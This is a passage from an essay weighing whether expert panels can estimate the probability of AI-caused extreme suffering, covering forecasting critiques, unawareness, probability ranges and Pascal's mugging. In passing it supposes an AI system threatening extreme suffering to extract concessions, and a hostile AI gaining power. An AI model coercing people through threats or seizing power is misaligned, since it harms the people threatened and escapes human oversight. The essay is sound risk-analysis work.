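| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, the attackers choose A if both would work. The probability of attack A is 0%, 40% or 30%, depending on what the attackers can learn, and the defender could not work out which, however expert they were about the targets. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option with the least bad worst case, which here means protecting both.

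The attackers might also read the estimates. If experts rank five attacks by likelihood and the attackers always pick the one in the middle, the ranking will be wrong every time. Brown and Cox note in a reply to critics that a careful judgment is less accurate than a random guess against such an opponent.

Extreme suffering that someone causes deliberately has the same problem. An AI system seeking concessions would look for the threat its target feared most, and a panel's published report might help it choose. Other routes involve no opponent, such as a company running miserable digital workers because they are cheap, or a programmer's bug reversing a model's goal. A panel could use ordinary event trees for these. For threats, it would have to model what each side knows and wants. Brown and Cox think this is possible, but it is much harder when one side doesn't exist yet.

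### Nobody to represent

A SSHAC panel works within a technical community that can correct its mistakes. Volcanology has a similar community. Researchers on existential risk often cite one estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, but Beard and colleagues report that volcanologists tend to regard it as pessimistic and that most other estimates are lower. Anyone can find this out by asking a few volcanologists.

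For extreme suffering, there is nobody equivalent to ask, because no established field studies how the separate parts of an estimate fit together.

Discussion also seems to reduce disagreement less than it did in the SSHAC committee's trial workshops, where seismologists ended up giving the models similar weights. In the 2022 extinction tournament, AI experts had months to argue, and the middle half of their estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 still ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' reasons were mostly speculation, such as that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone. The forecasters had no data that would settle such disagreements, whereas seismologists can go back to the same recordings.

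### Estimates that change the risk

If a study finds a high earthquake hazard at a reactor, the owner may strengthen the building. That reduces the damage an earthquake would do but not how often earthquakes occur, so the hazard curve is still correct. A high estimate of the probability of extreme suffering from AI, however, might lead governments to ban the systems that could cause it, and the estimate would then be too high because people had believed it.

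Beard and colleagues generally assume that people will go on reducing risks about as much as they do now. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that AI has no clear baseline of this kind. Forecasters can estimate how often an asteroid would hit without human action, but human action creates the danger from AI, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions. A panel can partly avoid this problem by giving separate estimates for two or three specified policies, as the Delphi survey of AI risks did.

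People can also skew their estimates to serve a cause. Beard and colleagues mention a researcher who, when estimating the chance of nuclear war, openly selected evidence to avoid seeming alarmist. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI safety researchers face the opposite pressure, because a high probability of doom can signal commitment. Power companies also have an interest in low hazard estimates, since higher ones can mean expensive repairs, but a regulator with its own experts checks their work. A charity worried about s-risks and a group of AI companies could each pay for a panel to answer the same question, with the same reviewers. If the charity's panel gave a much higher figure, readers would at least know in which direction funding had influenced the estimates.

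### Too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They would presumably object even more strongly to probabilities of extreme suffering.

They write that if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, listeners would ask for evidence before worrying. For extinction from AI, a forecaster has neither similar past events nor a trusted theory to base a probability on. That leaves personal judgement, which others might accept from someone with a good record, but a good record at forecasting elections doesn't make someone an authority on aliens. They also calculate that it would take about 100 million scored forecasts to detect a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1%.

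Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, which shouldn't rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it banned companies from releasing AI models openly, the companies could fairly ask why, and "some forecasters said 3%" would be a poor answer. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts in academic work or as a help with private decisions, and they think governments can use forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs.

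Narayanan and Kapoor's essay calls restrictions on AI unnecessary and likely to make things worse. One reader replied that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it protects the people a restriction would affect and does nothing for those who would suffer without it. In the case of extreme suffering, most of the victims would be minds that don't exist yet and so can't object.

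Their criticism is most convincing against surveys that publish little more than an average. They ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence. A SSHAC-style report would do that at length, but it still couldn't supply the missing frequencies or theory.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni makes a more radical argument about what he calls unawareness. People who want to do the most good for everyone, however far away or far in the future, have thought of only a few of the ways their actions might turn out, and only roughly. For example, "AI takes over" covers futures that differ enormously in how much suffering they contain.

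Missing branches in an event tree make the estimated probability of a disaster too low, and an analyst can raise the estimate to allow for them. Someone choosing between actions has a harder task, because they also need to know how each action would change the outcomes they haven't thought of. Suppose a campaign to protect digital minds from cruelty would reduce the chance of extreme suffering by one in 10,000 through the routes its organisers have considered. It might also make people sympathetic to AI systems in general, which could make it easier for a hostile one to gain power. If the effects that the organisers have overlooked or barely understand could move the chance by up to three in 10,000 in either direction, the campaign might do anything from reducing it by four in 10,000 to raising it by two. DiGiovanni argues that picking a single figure from such a range is arbitrary, that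 the same is true of every other action, and that concern for the good of all therefore gives no reason to prefer one action to another.

Critics reply that everyone is always in this position. For example, nobody can list every way a sandwich might kill them, but people still eat sandwiches. DiGiovanni answers that people know roughly how sandwiches affect them and have eaten many. Another reply is that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out on average. DiGiovanni sees no reason to expect an exact balance, since the possibilities people happen to think of aren't a random sample.

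In August 2026 a competition on the Effective Altruism Forum invited people to refute the argument, and it drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The three judges awarded several prizes but withheld the largest, worth up to $50,000, because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the judges, so their decision isn't strong evidence that the argument is right.

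The argument would be a weaker objection to a panel's forecast than to a plan to improve the whole future. The panel only has to forecast whether a defined event will happen by 2100, and a government might care mainly about this century. But many of the people most interested in s-risks want to reduce suffering over all of time, so they can't set the problem aside as easily.

### Choices imply probabilities

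Refusing to give a number doesn't remove the need to decide. Suppose a government would pay $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, to avoid an extreme-suffering outcome for certain. Officials propose a $10 million programme that would remove a tenth of the risk. If the probability of the outcome is p, the programme is worth

0.1 × p × $100 trillion,

which is more than its cost if p is above one in a million. A government that believes these figures and still turns the programme down is acting as if the probability were lower than that, even if no minister ever mentions a probability.

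Beard and colleagues argue that setting priorities among risks, or accepting more of one risk to reduce another, requires some quantification. They also point out that people who state a subjective probability have to give reasons for it, which others can challenge. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that numbers let people track who has been right about AI progress. It recommends using numbers alongside scenarios and predictions in words.

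But the government in this example needs to know only whether the probability is above or below one in a million, and a panel that can't choose between 0.1% and 1% can still answer that.

### Ranges, sets and rankings

A panel could therefore report a range. Philosophers often go further and represent an uncertain person's beliefs as a set of complete probability distributions that each fit the evidence. Under the maximality rule, such a person should prefer one action to another only if the first does better on average under every distribution. If the panel's range is one in 100,000 to one in 100, the rule favours funding the $10 million programme, because even the lowest value is above one in a million. If the range starts at one in 100 million, the rule favours neither funding the programme nor rejecting it. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) that, under deep uncertainty,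 the rule conflicts with many of the priorities that effective altruists have proposed.

Under this rule, a single pessimistic or optimistic outlier among the distributions can prevent a verdict. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place in the 2026 competition, would replace the rule's yes-or-no answer with a degree of preference. One formula divides the gap between the midpoints of two actions' ranges of expected value by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. For the programme with the wide range, the result is 0.9998, which is nearly a clear yes, since 1 would mean that the ranges only just touch. But the midpoint depends almost entirely on the top of the range, so the formula is too sensitive to the highest answer, as the arithmetic mean is. In the judges' comments that Aldred and Tremlett published, one judge objected that the edges of such ranges are too fuzzy for the formula to guide anybody.

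The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that even under the maximality rule some choices are clearly bad. For example, a charity could fund research on AI conflict or research on digital workers, each of which does 10 units of good if its subject is the main danger and none otherwise. It could also fund a general project that does 4 units either way. Neither specialised project beats the general one under every probability, but tossing a coin between them does 5 units of good on average whatever the probability is. So the charity has a reason not to choose the general project, though it still doesn't know which specialised project is better.

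Some philosophers reject probability ranges. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has an exact probability. The argument uses two bets on the same event, offered one after the other. One loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse, so taking both guarantees a $5 profit. Someone whose probability is "between 10% and 80%" might turn down both, because each loses money on average for some probabilities in that range, and so miss the guaranteed profit. A defender of ranges can answer that a person who knows both bets are coming should plan to take both.

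Experts can rank outcomes more easily than they can assign probabilities to them. The public's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI changed 600,000-fold with the form of the question, but its ratio to their estimate for extinction from all causes hardly changed. A panel might therefore be able to say which of two routes to extreme suffering is more likely, even if it can't say how likely either is. That would help a charity that has already decided to work on s-risks, but not a government deciding whether to spend anything on them.

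Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help across a wide range of estimates, including when the risk is negligible. Requiring developers to report bugs that reverse a model's goal would qualify, since it would also catch ordinary faults. But some measures against extreme suffering have no other benefit, and somebody has to judge the probability for those. Brown and Cox suggest choosing the option with the least bad worst case, which also works poorly here. Their worst case was 342,000 deaths, but when the worst case is trillions of minds in agony, the same rule could justify spending almost any amount on almost any chance of preventing it.

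### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss leads to the same difficulty. The Center for Reducing Suffering illustrates it with a story in which a stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for $100 and promises to return an infinite sum tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe the promise, but if he gives it any probability above zero, his expected profit is infinite, so he seems obliged to pay.

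An extreme outcome can dominate the comparison even when the numbers are finite. In the earlier example of two analysts extending a panel's answers, the straight line gave more than 10²⁰ years of distress a chance of one in 10 million, and multiplying the two gives 10¹³ years. The same line gave 10¹⁴ years of distress a chance of one in 10,000, which gives 10¹⁰ years. By this rough measure, the more extreme outcome matters 1,000 times as much as the other under the straight line, but about 250 times less under the other analyst's lognormal curve. Someone who used the straight line would put nearly all their effort into an outcome that no expert had been asked about.

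One remedy is to treat probabilities below some cut-off as zero. Pascal could then refuse to hand over his money, and little would be lost, since a calculated probability of one in 50 trillion means little when the calculation may contain a mistake. But it is hard to decide where to put the cut-off and what to apply it to. With a cut-off of one in a million, someone could divide a danger with a probability of one in 10,000 into 1,000 scenarios of one in 10 million each and ignore them all. The cut-off should therefore apply to the total probability of a whole class of outcomes.

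The Center replies that s-risks, taken together, aren't improbable enough to ignore. It notes that even if digital minds turned out to be impossible, industrial animal farming and oppressive governments could still cause suffering on an astronomical scale. This is a fair point about the whole future, including animals, but it is much weaker for the question proposed earlier, which excludes animals and stops at 2100. Even if 10 billion people spent every year until then in agony, the total would be under 1% of the threshold of 100 trillion years. Every route to a yes therefore requires digital minds, and the probabilities of those routes are strongly correlated.

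Still, a low probability alone doesn't make something a Pascal's mugging. The rules for Yucca Mountain covered events with a chance of one in 10,000 over 10,000 years, and engineers treated that as a normal part of their job. If a panel could defend a probability of one in 1,000 for extreme suffering, a government could treat it the same way. The comparison with Pascal becomes apt at one in a trillion, when the case for acting rests almost entirely on the size of the loss.

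### When a factor of 1,000 matters

Suppose a panel puts the chance of extreme suffering at 1%, but its figure may be 1,000 times too high, which would make the true chance one in 100,000. The $10 million programme is worth its cost at any probability above one in a million, so the government should fund it either way. If removing a tenth of the risk instead cost $10 billion, it would be worthwhile only at a probability above one in 1,000. The government should then pay if the chance is 1%, but not if it is one in 100,000.

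As Brown and Cox point out, information that can't change a decision has no value, however much it improves the estimate. A government considering only the cheap programme would waste money on a second panel. If it were considering the expensive programme, a second panel could save it $10 billion, provided the panel could distinguish a probability of 1% from one in 100,000.
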